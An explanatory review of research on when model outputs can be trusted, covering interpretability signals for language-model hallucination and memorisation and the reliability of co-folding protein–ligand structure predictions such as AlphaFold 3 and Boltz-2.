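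The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of songs released after the models were trained.

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and it could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly rarer. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the known-name feature was strengthened. Effects were weaker in two larger models.

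The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, so these results are weak evidence of how much the features matter in normal use. A removal test provides better evidence because it changes the activations less. When Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

The results for predicting errors are more modest. One feature in the older chat model Gemma 2B is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Among questions the model did not refuse, this feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The study doesn't test whether token probabilities do any worse, which a user would need to know.

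In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks something, and the model declines unless they are suppressed. If the name is familiar, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. The model gives basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, but declines to name one for the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

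This mechanism may explain some invented answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. But the researchers needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features in a question about Michael Jordan did not make the model refuse. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

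### Wrong answers about familiar subjects

The Karpathy error suggests that an internal signal of familiarity will miss mistakes about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12,293 factual questions. The researchers sorted wrong answers by how much each depended on the question's subject. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and recorded how far the model's output probabilities moved.

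An error counted as associated if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city many texts mention with him. If the probabilities changed less, the error counted as unassociated, as when the model gives a wrong birthplace for someone who rarely appears in its training data.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

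| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes detect unassociated errors well, but so do page views, which need no access to the model. On associated errors, simple signals such as page views are no better than chance, and even the best probe is of little use. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since an associated error must depend on the name much as correct answers do. But associated errors also overlapped with correct answers in parts of the network that the researchers had not used for sorting.

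Associated errors are more common for popular subjects. In the most popular group, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Even a perfect detector of unassociated errors would therefore let through 66 of every 100 answers, and 14 of those 66 (21%) would be wrong.

Training the model to refuse has the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse on unassociated errors. It then refused on 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated errors, about the same rate as on questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Yax and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models to express confidence, which followed consistency on unfamiliar topics.

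The activations can also come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an "observer" model processes an answer together with the material it should be based on, and a probe uses the observer's activations to detect unsupported statements. With four different observers, AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. The same observers did much worse when asked for a verdict, scoring 0.42 to 0.73, and a small model built for checking facts scored 0.663. Because the observer did not write the answers, its activations can't have caused the errors they predict.

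The probe's confidence values were less robust than its ranking. They matched the overall error rate of 34.9%, but calibration error reached 0.121 on individual tasks. The flag also became much less accurate for models that made errors only about 10% of the time. A user would have to recalibrate the probe for each new model or task. The probe also needs source material to compare answers with, so it can't check an answer a model gives from memory.

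### A direction for reasoning questions

A flag for recall has to separate answers the model remembered from answers it worked out. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates the two in four families of open models. They used one group of questions that call for reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and another that call for memory, such as what a country's capital is. MMLU-Pro mixes both kinds, so they had GPT-4o rate each of its questions from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning) and split them at 0.5.

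Subtracting one group's mean activation at the last token of the question from the other's gave a direction that separated the two groups across subjects, question formats and languages. Projections onto this direction also rose with GPT-4o's ratings, with rank correlations of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary between the groups.

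These labels describe the question, not how the model produced its answer. Suppose a model has memorised "27 × 14 = 378" from a worksheet. GPT-4o would still label the question as a reasoning question, and the model's activations might well match that label, because they are recorded before it produces any of the answer. The direction could accurately detect questions that look like mathematics and still give no information about recall.

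A direct test, based on counterfactual memorisation, would compare models trained with and without a particular problem and check whether the direction gives different values when both answer it correctly. Without such a test, the direction has little advantage over asking GPT-4o to rate the question, which doesn't require access to the model's activations.

Hong and colleagues improved accuracy on both reasoning and memory questions by adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions. They already knew each question's type when they chose whether to add or subtract, and they tuned the strength on separate questions of the same type. The result is evidence that the direction affects how well the model answers, but it doesn't show that an individual answer was recalled.

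### Removing recitation from the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in a model's weights instead of its activations. Loss curvature here means how sharply the error rises as the weights change, whereas Sule and colleagues measured how the error responds to changes in an image.

The curvature is usually high for a single memorised example, because a small change to the weights it depends on ruins the recall. But different examples depend on different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one example and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The average curvature is then 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Averaging therefore makes directions that serve only a few memorised examples look flatter than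 directions that many examples share.

Calculating the full curvature is infeasible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each weight matrix. They ran ordinary text through the model and measured the covariance of the activations entering the matrix and of the error gradients at its output. Pairing the main directions of the activations with those of the gradients gives a set of components, and the estimated curvature of each component is the product of the variances along its two directions. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. In OLMo 2 7B, they did this in three of the 32 layers.

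The model correctly recited 99.9% of a set of memorised passages from its training data before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that needs examples of the text to be forgotten reduced recitation of the passages almost as much, to 6.0%, but reduced recitation of the quotations only to 60.0%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

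Other abilities suffered to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one school arithmetic problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also harmed recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

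The damage to arithmetic has at least two explanations. The model may have memorised many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which is right, so low curvature marks parts of the network that have narrow uses, and memorisation is only one such use. A flag could compare the edited and unedited models' answers and treat any that changed as recalled. The sheep problem shows how this flag could be wrong, because a sum that the model had calculated might change too.

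The result was clearer for an image classifier, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled 10% of its training photographs. The edit cut the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The edited classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

In the larger language model, the curvature method is only slightly better than a simpler one, which deletes components by size using a standard decomposition that needs no data. The simpler method left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature method had a clearer lead on quotations in a model with a billion parameters.

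### A correct sum behind a wrong answer

The classifier recovered true labels, which showed that memorising a wrong label need not erase what a model has learned. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of memorisation inside small language models they trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong sum. For example, its training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Each wrong sum differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could fit these examples only by memorising them.

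Du and colleagues focused on the first digit of the answer. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It began to reproduce the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps. By the end it had memorised nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

They then applied the model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. For the memorised sums, layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%, so the model was computing the correct sum and then replacing it with the memorised answer.

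A second model learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Working out the answer requires identifying the mentor first, a step that recalling a memorised answer should not need. But when Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the model also became worse at reproducing memorised wrong answers. The model was using the results of its reasoning to recall those answers, so finding the steps of a calculation in a model's activations doesn't show that its answer came from that calculation.

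A conflict between an earlier layer and the final answer could flag recalled errors. It would miss correct recalled answers, since the two would then agree. Du and colleagues used models with only four and eight layers, and did not test such a flag on single outputs. In a large model, early layers may also favour a different answer because the calculation is unfinished.

### Checking the mechanism instead of the score

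*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes that benchmarks check how a model reaches its answers. In its example, a small language model turns an English request into SQL, a language for querying databases. A request to "pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become a query for the column `website` in the table `backup`. The model can find these names in the schema, a description of the database that comes with the request.

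Habibi and colleagues trained one model with schemas and an otherwise identical one without them. The model trained without schemas still got 93.5% of table and column names right when tested without a schema on requests it had not seen. The other model scored 99.1% with the schema available. Habibi and colleagues call the model trained without schemas a memorising one, but it may have learned a regularity of this data set, such as that "url" usually stands for `website`, which would fail on a database that used a different name.

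The check tests each of 100 requests against three rules. Replacing the relevant word in the schema must shift the model's preference between answers by a set amount. Patching the original word's activations back into a single layer must undo at least 90% of that shift. That layer must also be the one where patching works most often across all the requests, which would suggest that the model reuses one mechanism.

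The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of requests, and the one trained without them on 59%. Habibi and colleagues point out that this 17-point gap is wider than the gap of about 6 points in name accuracy. But the share of fully correct queries differed even more, at 94.0% against 72.1%, and measuring it doesn't require access to activations.

The check is also weak evidence about a single answer. If half the answers come from each model, then 76 of every 135 that pass, or 56%, come from the model trained with schemas, so a pass identifies the model only slightly better than chance. A simpler version would change the schema and see whether the query changes too, which is close to the first of the three rules. The check also needs a task with one agreed method, so it would be hard to apply to an open-ended question.

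### The signals against the four conditions

No signal meets all four conditions. The probes come closest for predicting errors. The interventions give better evidence about mechanisms but mostly describe whole models.

| Study | Judges a single output | Survives new domains | Model uses the signal | Beats cheaper signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Moderately, AUROC 0.73 for errors | Features work across four kinds of name | Yes for refusals, not tested for the error feature | Not compared |
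| Cheang and colleagues | Well for unassociated errors, poorly for associated ones | Not tested | Not tested for the probes | Slightly for unassociated errors |
| *Grounding Probes* | Well, if source material is available | Ranking does, calibration does not | No, it comes from another model | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Only the type of question | Yes, across subjects and languages | Yes, it affects accuracy | Not compared with a classifier of the text |
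| Merullo and colleagues | No | Yes, for recitation of new passages | Yes | Narrowly, in the larger model |
| Du and colleagues | Possibly, but not tested | Two artificial tasks only | Yes | Not compared |
| Habibi and colleagues | Poorly | One task only | Yes, the check requires it | No |

### Features in scientific models

Researchers have applied the same tools to models of proteins, genomes and cells. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews this work and reports mixed results. Using sparse autoencoders, researchers found features in the protein model ESM-2 that correspond to well-known concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind.

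The company Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, did similar work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes features for stretches of DNA that code for proteins, boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and DNA left behind by viruses. Some features match the shapes the resulting proteins fold into. Steering with these features showed early promise but was considerably harder than in a language model.

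The evidence from cell models is less encouraging. Some researchers had used the attention patterns of scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells each, to infer which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether attention predicts which genes respond when experimenters reduce another gene's activity. Geneformer's attention predicted this with an AUROC of 0.70, the same as a simple correlation between the activities of two genes. The variance of each gene's activity scored 0.88, even though it takes no account of which gene the experimenters changed.

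Kendiukhov then combined attention with simple statistics for each gene, but the AUROC did not improve. He also tested the model's attention heads, which are parts of the network that pass information between positions in the input. Switching off the 50 heads, out of 324, that best matched known gene regulation made no significant difference, although switching off 20 random heads did. In another type of cell, attention did beat correlation, but variance still beat both.

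A later study, Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), found more than 82,000 features in the activations of Geneformer and about 24,500 in those of scGPT, the same two models. Between 29% and 59% of the features, depending on the layer, matched known biology, such as cell division or DNA repair. Geneformer's predictions also depended on some of these features. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-understood ones in turn, removing the typical feature affected predictions for its own genes 2.4 times as strongly as those for other genes.

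He then compared the features with experiments that turned down transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the model had learned which genes each factor controls, the features for those genes should respond specifically. They did for only 3 of 48 factors, and for 5 after he added cells from other tissues to the autoencoder's training. The models had learned which genes tend to be active together, but hardly any of the causal links between them. This fits the finding of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues that such models did not beat simple baselines at predicting the effects of changing a gene.

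Posner and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on models that accurately predicted the paths of planets, but whose internals contained no sign of Newton's laws. They argue that interpretability explains the model rather than the world, so it can't recover a law the model never learned.

A feature with a clear meaning therefore isn't evidence that a prediction is correct. A feature for a protein helix is active wherever the model detects a helix, even where there is none. And when the feature is right, the prediction may still be wrong for another reason. A feature in the chemist's melting-point model might identify every alcohol correctly, while the prediction for one of them is 60 degrees off because of how its crystals pack. Before using the feature to flag reliable predictions, she would have to show on compounds held back from training that errors are smaller when it is active,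 and that it predicts errors better than distance from the training data does.

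## How far to trust a predicted protein–ligand structure

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing what the protein does. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a protein, and its pose is its position, orientation and shape in the pocket. A co-folding model predicts the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together, from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and most similar models are diffusion models, so each run can give a different structure, and users usually generate several for the same input.

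Suppose the chemist is working on a drug, and the predicted pose has one end of her molecule facing an empty corner of the pocket. She spends a month making versions with an extra group to fill that corner. If the molecule binds the other way round, the new group points into the surrounding water and the month is lost. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* warns that such errors can waste substantial time and money in drug projects. They are also hard to notice. The blog post *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* points out that many experiments show whether a compound binds, but few apart from X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy can show where it binds.

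Researchers score a pose by its root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. They line up the predicted and experimental pockets, measure how far each ligand atom is from its true position, and take the square root of the average squared distance. Most studies count a pose as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). For scale, a single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

### What pLDDT and ipTM estimate

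Co-folding models report confidence scores for their predictions. The pLDDT, on a scale of 0 to 100, estimates how well the distances between an atom or amino acid and its neighbours match the real structure. The ipTM, on a scale of 0 to 1, estimates how accurately the model has placed two molecules relative to each other, here the protein and the ligand. Neither score is the probability that the pose is correct or a measure of how strongly the ligand binds.

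pLDDT is a useful flag for single proteins. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) give the usual interpretation, which is that a score above 70 means the protein's backbone is probably right but some side chains may be misplaced, and a score above 90 means the structure very likely agrees closely with experiment. They add that it is still unclear how to interpret the score for individual ligand atoms, although the same general trend seems to hold.

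Single proteins are also easier for the model itself to predict. AlphaFold 2, an earlier model that predicted only proteins, drew on billions of protein sequences, in which amino acids that touch each other tend to evolve together. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that co-folding models have no comparable source of information about ligands. These models learn about ligand poses from experimental structures, which are scarce for most drug-like molecules.

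### Accuracy by similarity to the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues built Runs N' Poses, the benchmark with similarity bins, from 2,600 high-quality protein–ligand structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models they compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Each model made 25 predictions per structure. A prediction counted as successful only if it had an RMSD below 2 Å and reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein.

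The similarity score is the product of two numbers, both measured against the closest training structure: how much the ligand overlaps with the training ligand in shape and chemical features, and the share of the pocket's amino acids that line up with the training pocket. If the overlap is 0.8 and the share is 0.6, the similarity is 48 out of 100. So a familiar ligand in an unfamiliar pocket scores low, as does an unusual pose in a familiar pocket.

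All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. The blog post describes the decline as almost linear, with success rates clearly below the usual 80–90% once similarity drops under 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that in the hardest bin, where similarity is below 20, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 28.9% of 90 ligands, ESMFold2 on 27.8%, Protenix on 21.1% and OpenDDE on 15.6%. With so few ligands, AlphaFold 3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%.

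An overall success rate hides this decline, because most new structures resemble old ones. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older benchmark. A model that predicts 85% of cases correctly when similarity is above 50, and 40% when it is below, would score 74% on Runs N' Poses and 79% on PoseBusters. *Pearl* (2025) reports that the newer model Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, with five predictions allowed per structure. The pooled figure doesn't show how much of this improvement comes from unfamiliar complexes. Isomorphic Labs describes one complex in the lowest similarity bin that its newer system predicts correctly and AlphaFold 3 does not.

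Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. Their best evidence comes from a nearest-neighbour lookup. They took the most similar training structure, copied its ligand's position, fitted the new ligand to it and made small adjustments to remove collisions. In the high-similarity bins, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3, measured by RMSD. Finding the most similar structure required knowing the true pose, which gave the lookup an unfair advantage and means a chemist couldn't use it on a new compound. But the result shows that copying is enough to score well in those bins.

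They also tested whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder by running a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a pocket. Given the correct shape of the protein, the program did about equally well in every bin. Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of structures than Boltz-1, which moved more test cases into the familiar bins but did not noticeably raise accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

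These results are only indirect evidence of memorisation. Measuring it directly would require retraining a model without the similar structures. A model that had learned a real but limited regularity would also do best close to its training data. Either way, a success rate from familiar complexes does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Binding sites that cannot bind

Masters and colleagues tested more directly whether the models respond to the chemistry of the pocket. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. CDK2's pocket holds ATP partly through positively charged amino acids that attract ATP's negative charges. They replaced the 11 amino acids closest to ATP in three different ways and had four co-folding models predict each altered complex. They also simulated how the atoms move to estimate how much of the time ATP would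 stay bound.

| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All close to the true pose, at 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All keep ATP in much the same pose |
| All 11 replaced by bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, and the others stay biased towards it |
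| Each replaced by a dissimilar amino acid | 0% | ATP stays in the pocket, in some cases overlapping with protein atoms |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulation suggests that ATP could still bind to the emptied pocket. The other two changes made binding physically impossible, but the models still predicted it.

Because CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, the researchers repeated the test on a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models again gave almost the same pose after every change to the protein, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein. On a standard set of 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the original pose in more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly. High confidence did not rule out this error. Among complexes with a confidence above 80, the ligand was still within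 2 Å of its original position in 42% to 52% of the altered versions, compared with 78% of the unaltered ones.

The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one at a time, which removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which the researchers regard as the expected response. Their own simulation suggests that this was too early, since glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two.

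The likely cause is that the model's input barely changes. Before predicting a structure, most of these models look up related protein sequences and known structures, and changing 11 amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects that search. Most of the original poses were right, but the test shows that a model can give a correct pose for reasons that have little to do with the forces in the pocket. That matters to a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation in the pocket would make a tumour or virus resistant to her drug, because the model may return the same pose with or without the mutation.

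### Choosing among 25 poses

A chemist with 25 predicted poses for one complex has to choose one and decide whether to believe it. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested how well confidence scores help with each decision. They used 13,396 sets of 25 poses from seven models on the Runs N' Poses benchmark.

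Choosing the pose with the highest ipTM gave a correct one in 60.4% of sets, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. The difference is small partly because in 74.6% of sets the 25 poses were either all correct or all wrong, so the choice could not matter. In the remaining sets, ipTM succeeded 61.4% of the time and random choice 54.3%, which suggests that ipTM has some ability to pick the better pose.

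The top-ranked prediction can also depend on the kind of processor used. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 with the same random seed on different kinds of processor, and the top-ranked prediction changed about a fifth of the time on 39 recent targets.

ipTM distinguished correct from incorrect chosen poses with an average AUROC of 0.757, ranging from 0.612 to 0.839 across models. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the ipTM threshold that best separated the two was 0.99 for Protenix, 0.95 for Boltz-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.75 for Chai-1. An ipTM of 0.9 therefore suggests a correct pose if it comes from Chai-1, but an incorrect one if it comes from Protenix.

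Broster and colleagues propose measuring how well the 25 poses agree, as in an ensemble, except that a single model supplies all the predictions. Their CORE score takes the distance d, in ångströms of RMSD, from each pose to each of its three nearest neighbours, and counts any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å:

CORE = 1 − average of [min(d, 2) / 2]

Suppose a pose's three nearest neighbours are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 Å away. Dividing by 2 gives penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, or 0.10 on average. A pose with no neighbour within 2 Å has a penalty of 1. If 20 of the 25 poses are like the first and five are like the second, the average penalty is

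(20 × 0.10 + 5 × 1) / 25 = 0.28

and the CORE score is 0.72. If all 25 are like the first, it is 0.90. Most real sets agree closely. A quarter of those in the study scored at least 0.942 and another quarter 0.755 or less, so a score of 0.72 would be among the lowest.

CORE predicted whether the top-ranked pose was correct with an average AUROC of 0.866. Most of its advantage over ipTM is in finding failures. In the tenth of sets that CORE scored lowest, 5.8% of top poses were correct, compared with 27.3% in the tenth that ipTM scored lowest. In the highest-scoring tenths, the figures were 96.1% for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM. The exact formula matters little, since simply averaging the distance between poses gave an AUROC of 0.848.

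Agreement also predicted correctness better than similarity to the training data, which had an AUROC of 0.771. When the poses agreed closely but the complex was unfamiliar, 82.4% of the top poses were correct, compared with 30.7% when the complex was familiar but the poses scattered. For one complex with a similarity of just 4.6, all 25 poses from every model were correct. These models can therefore get an unfamiliar complex right, and agreement helps to identify when they have.

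### Why agreement can still mislead

Correct poses must agree with one another, but so can wrong ones if the model makes the same error every time. Agreement between poses cannot reveal such an error, and semantic entropy has the same limitation. Broster and colleagues grouped poses that were within 0.5 Å of one another. Even when all 25 fell into one group, only 93% of the poses were correct on average.

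The blog post gives an example where this is likely. Some proteins have a main pocket that most known ligands occupy and a second, allosteric pocket elsewhere. Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca selected 16 proteins with known ligands for both. Co-folding models placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but often put the allosteric ones in the main pocket. When the blog's author repeated the test with Boltz-1, five predictions each, the model placed most of the allosteric ligands more than 10 Å from their true positions. The training data probably included the true structures, but far more examples showed ligands in the main pocket.

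CORE can also miss a split between two pockets, because its formula uses only three neighbours. With 13 poses in one pocket and 12 in another, it can be 0.90, as high as for 25 poses in the same place. The average distance between all pairs of poses would reveal the split, so it is worth calculating as well.

The score also assumes that a ligand has one correct pose. Some ligands move between several, and a crystal structure may show only one. Broster and colleagues point out that a better model might reproduce this movement, and its poses would then disagree because the ligand itself moves. A CORE score is also not a probability, so the chemist would have to compare scores with outcomes on known structures to learn what 0.9 means for her model and her kind of protein.

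### New ligands in a familiar pocket

A large test on one protein suggests that co-folding models may do more than memorise. Mac1 is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, and a possible target for antiviral drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* used unreleased crystal structures of 551 ligands, of which 489 were clear enough to judge a pose. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed roughly 70% of these ligands within 2 Å of the crystal pose, Boltz-2 placed 53% and a conventional docking program 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful link to how chemically similar a ligand was to those in its training data.

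These new ligands bind in a pocket that was already known. Up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs, and most of the new ones were variations on four basic structures. Molecules that are chemically dissimilar can also bind in similar ways, which is why Škrinjar and colleagues compare poses. So the result is good evidence that the models can generalise to new ligands in a well-studied pocket, which is a common situation in drug development, when chemists try hundreds of variants on one target. It is little evidence of how the models would perform on a protein with no known ligands.

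The models often placed ligands correctly while getting the protein's shape wrong. Twenty of the ligands cause a loop of Mac1 to swing open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the open shape for none of them. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* also found that, in these two large families of drug targets, accurate ligand placement often came with the wrong overall protein shape. A correct ligand pose is therefore not evidence that the rest of the predicted structure is correct.

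### Predicting how strongly a ligand binds

Predicting affinity, the strength of binding, is a different task from predicting the pose, and a score that works for one may fail for the other. In the Mac1 study, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT for the ligand separated correct from incorrect poses with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for Boltz-2's predicted affinity. The researchers then tested how well scores could identify the binders among molecules that had already been tested against three other proteins. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.46, while docking scores reached 0.71 to 0.79. Docking had an advantage because it had been used to select the molecules, but pLDDT still performed near chance, so it is not a useful guide to binding.

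*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) compared predicted and measured affinities for 18,759 complexes, grouped by how many public structures existed for the same protein family. For Nesso-1, a co-folding model that predicts affinity, the correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.45 higher in families with more than 300 structures than in families with one. Boltz-2 showed the same pattern, but on fewer complexes. The ligand's similarity to known ligands made no such difference.

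A simpler model, a random forest, predicted binding affinity better on unfamiliar proteins. It received only the ligand's structural fragments and the protein's overall amino-acid composition, and it never trained on the family being tested. In families with at most five structures, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with measured affinity, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1. It also scored higher than Boltz-2, but on too few complexes to be sure it is better. Across all the data, predicting the average affinity of the protein's family gave a correlation of 0.56 on a random split, close to the 0.59 of a co-folding model.

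Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues caution that the number of public structures is only a stand-in for what a model trained on, and that well-studied families may be easier for other reasons. Their pose results support this, since a docking program that learns nothing from the family succeeded on 86% of 50 complexes from familiar families and 62% of 50 from unfamiliar ones. This conflicts with the equal results across bins in Runs N' Poses, so it remains unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the complexes being harder.

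Missing input also explains part of the gap in pose accuracy. Without an alignment of related protein sequences, Boltz-2 placed 66% of ligands correctly in familiar families and 2% in unfamiliar ones. With the alignment, accuracy stayed at 66% in familiar families and rose to 46% in unfamiliar ones. Skipping the alignment to save time therefore reduces accuracy most for unfamiliar proteins, where chemists most need help.

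### Predicting how often each shape occurs

Many proteins switch between shapes, and a drug may bind to only one of them. The population of a shape is the share of time the protein spends in it. The fraction of predictions with a given shape measures how often the model generates that shape, which may differ from its population. If 24 out of 25 predictions have the same shape, its population is not necessarily 96%.

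Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined both the structures Boltz-2 generates and the proportions in which it generates them. A shape with a probability of 0.0025% appears about once in 40,000 predictions, which is too rare for ordinary sampling to measure, so Hasyim steered the generation towards rare shapes and then corrected the counts for the steering. Boltz-2 usually produced accurate structures, but the proportions were wrong in nearly every case, mostly because it strongly favoured a single shape.

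For chignolin, a tiny artificial protein, Boltz-2 gave a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state, while the unfolded state has a probability of about 45% in experiments. EF-Tu, a protein that bacteria need to make other proteins, has an open shape when it binds the molecule GDP, but Boltz-2 gave this shape a probability of 0.0009%. The open structures it did generate were accurate, and a physical calculation gave no reason for the shape to be so rare. The model had apparently learned what the shape looks like but not how common it is.

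The errors can affect ligand poses too. For the antibiotic aurodox bound to EF-Tu, Boltz-2's most common pose, at 54%, was about 22 Å from the true site, and the true pose came second at 23%. Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In one, the most common pose was correct even though it was unlike anything in the training data. In another, every predicted pose was at least 20 Å from the true one and resembled training ligands far more than the true pose did. The study covers one model and a few chosen systems, and often compares the model with approximate energy calculations because no measured populations exist. But errors as large as chignolin's rule out treating Boltz-2's proportions as populations.

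### Steps before trusting a pose

The chemist could check a predicted pose as follows.

1. **State the question.** The checks below concern the pose. If she needs to know how strongly the compound binds or how often the pocket is open, she needs separate evidence.
2. **Look for relatives.** She should search the public structures from before the model's training cutoff for the same protein family and for similar ligands in the same pocket. She can't calculate the Runs N' Poses similarity without the true pose, so this gives only a rough idea. If nearly all known ligands occupy one pocket and hers might bind elsewhere, she should be especially suspicious of a pose in the popular one.
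3. **Generate at least 25 poses from several random seeds**, with the sequence alignment included, and discard the impossible ones. Škrinjar and colleagues found protein and ligand atoms too close together in 23.4% of predictions, and a mirror-image version of part of the ligand in 16%. Free software such as PoseBusters detects both.
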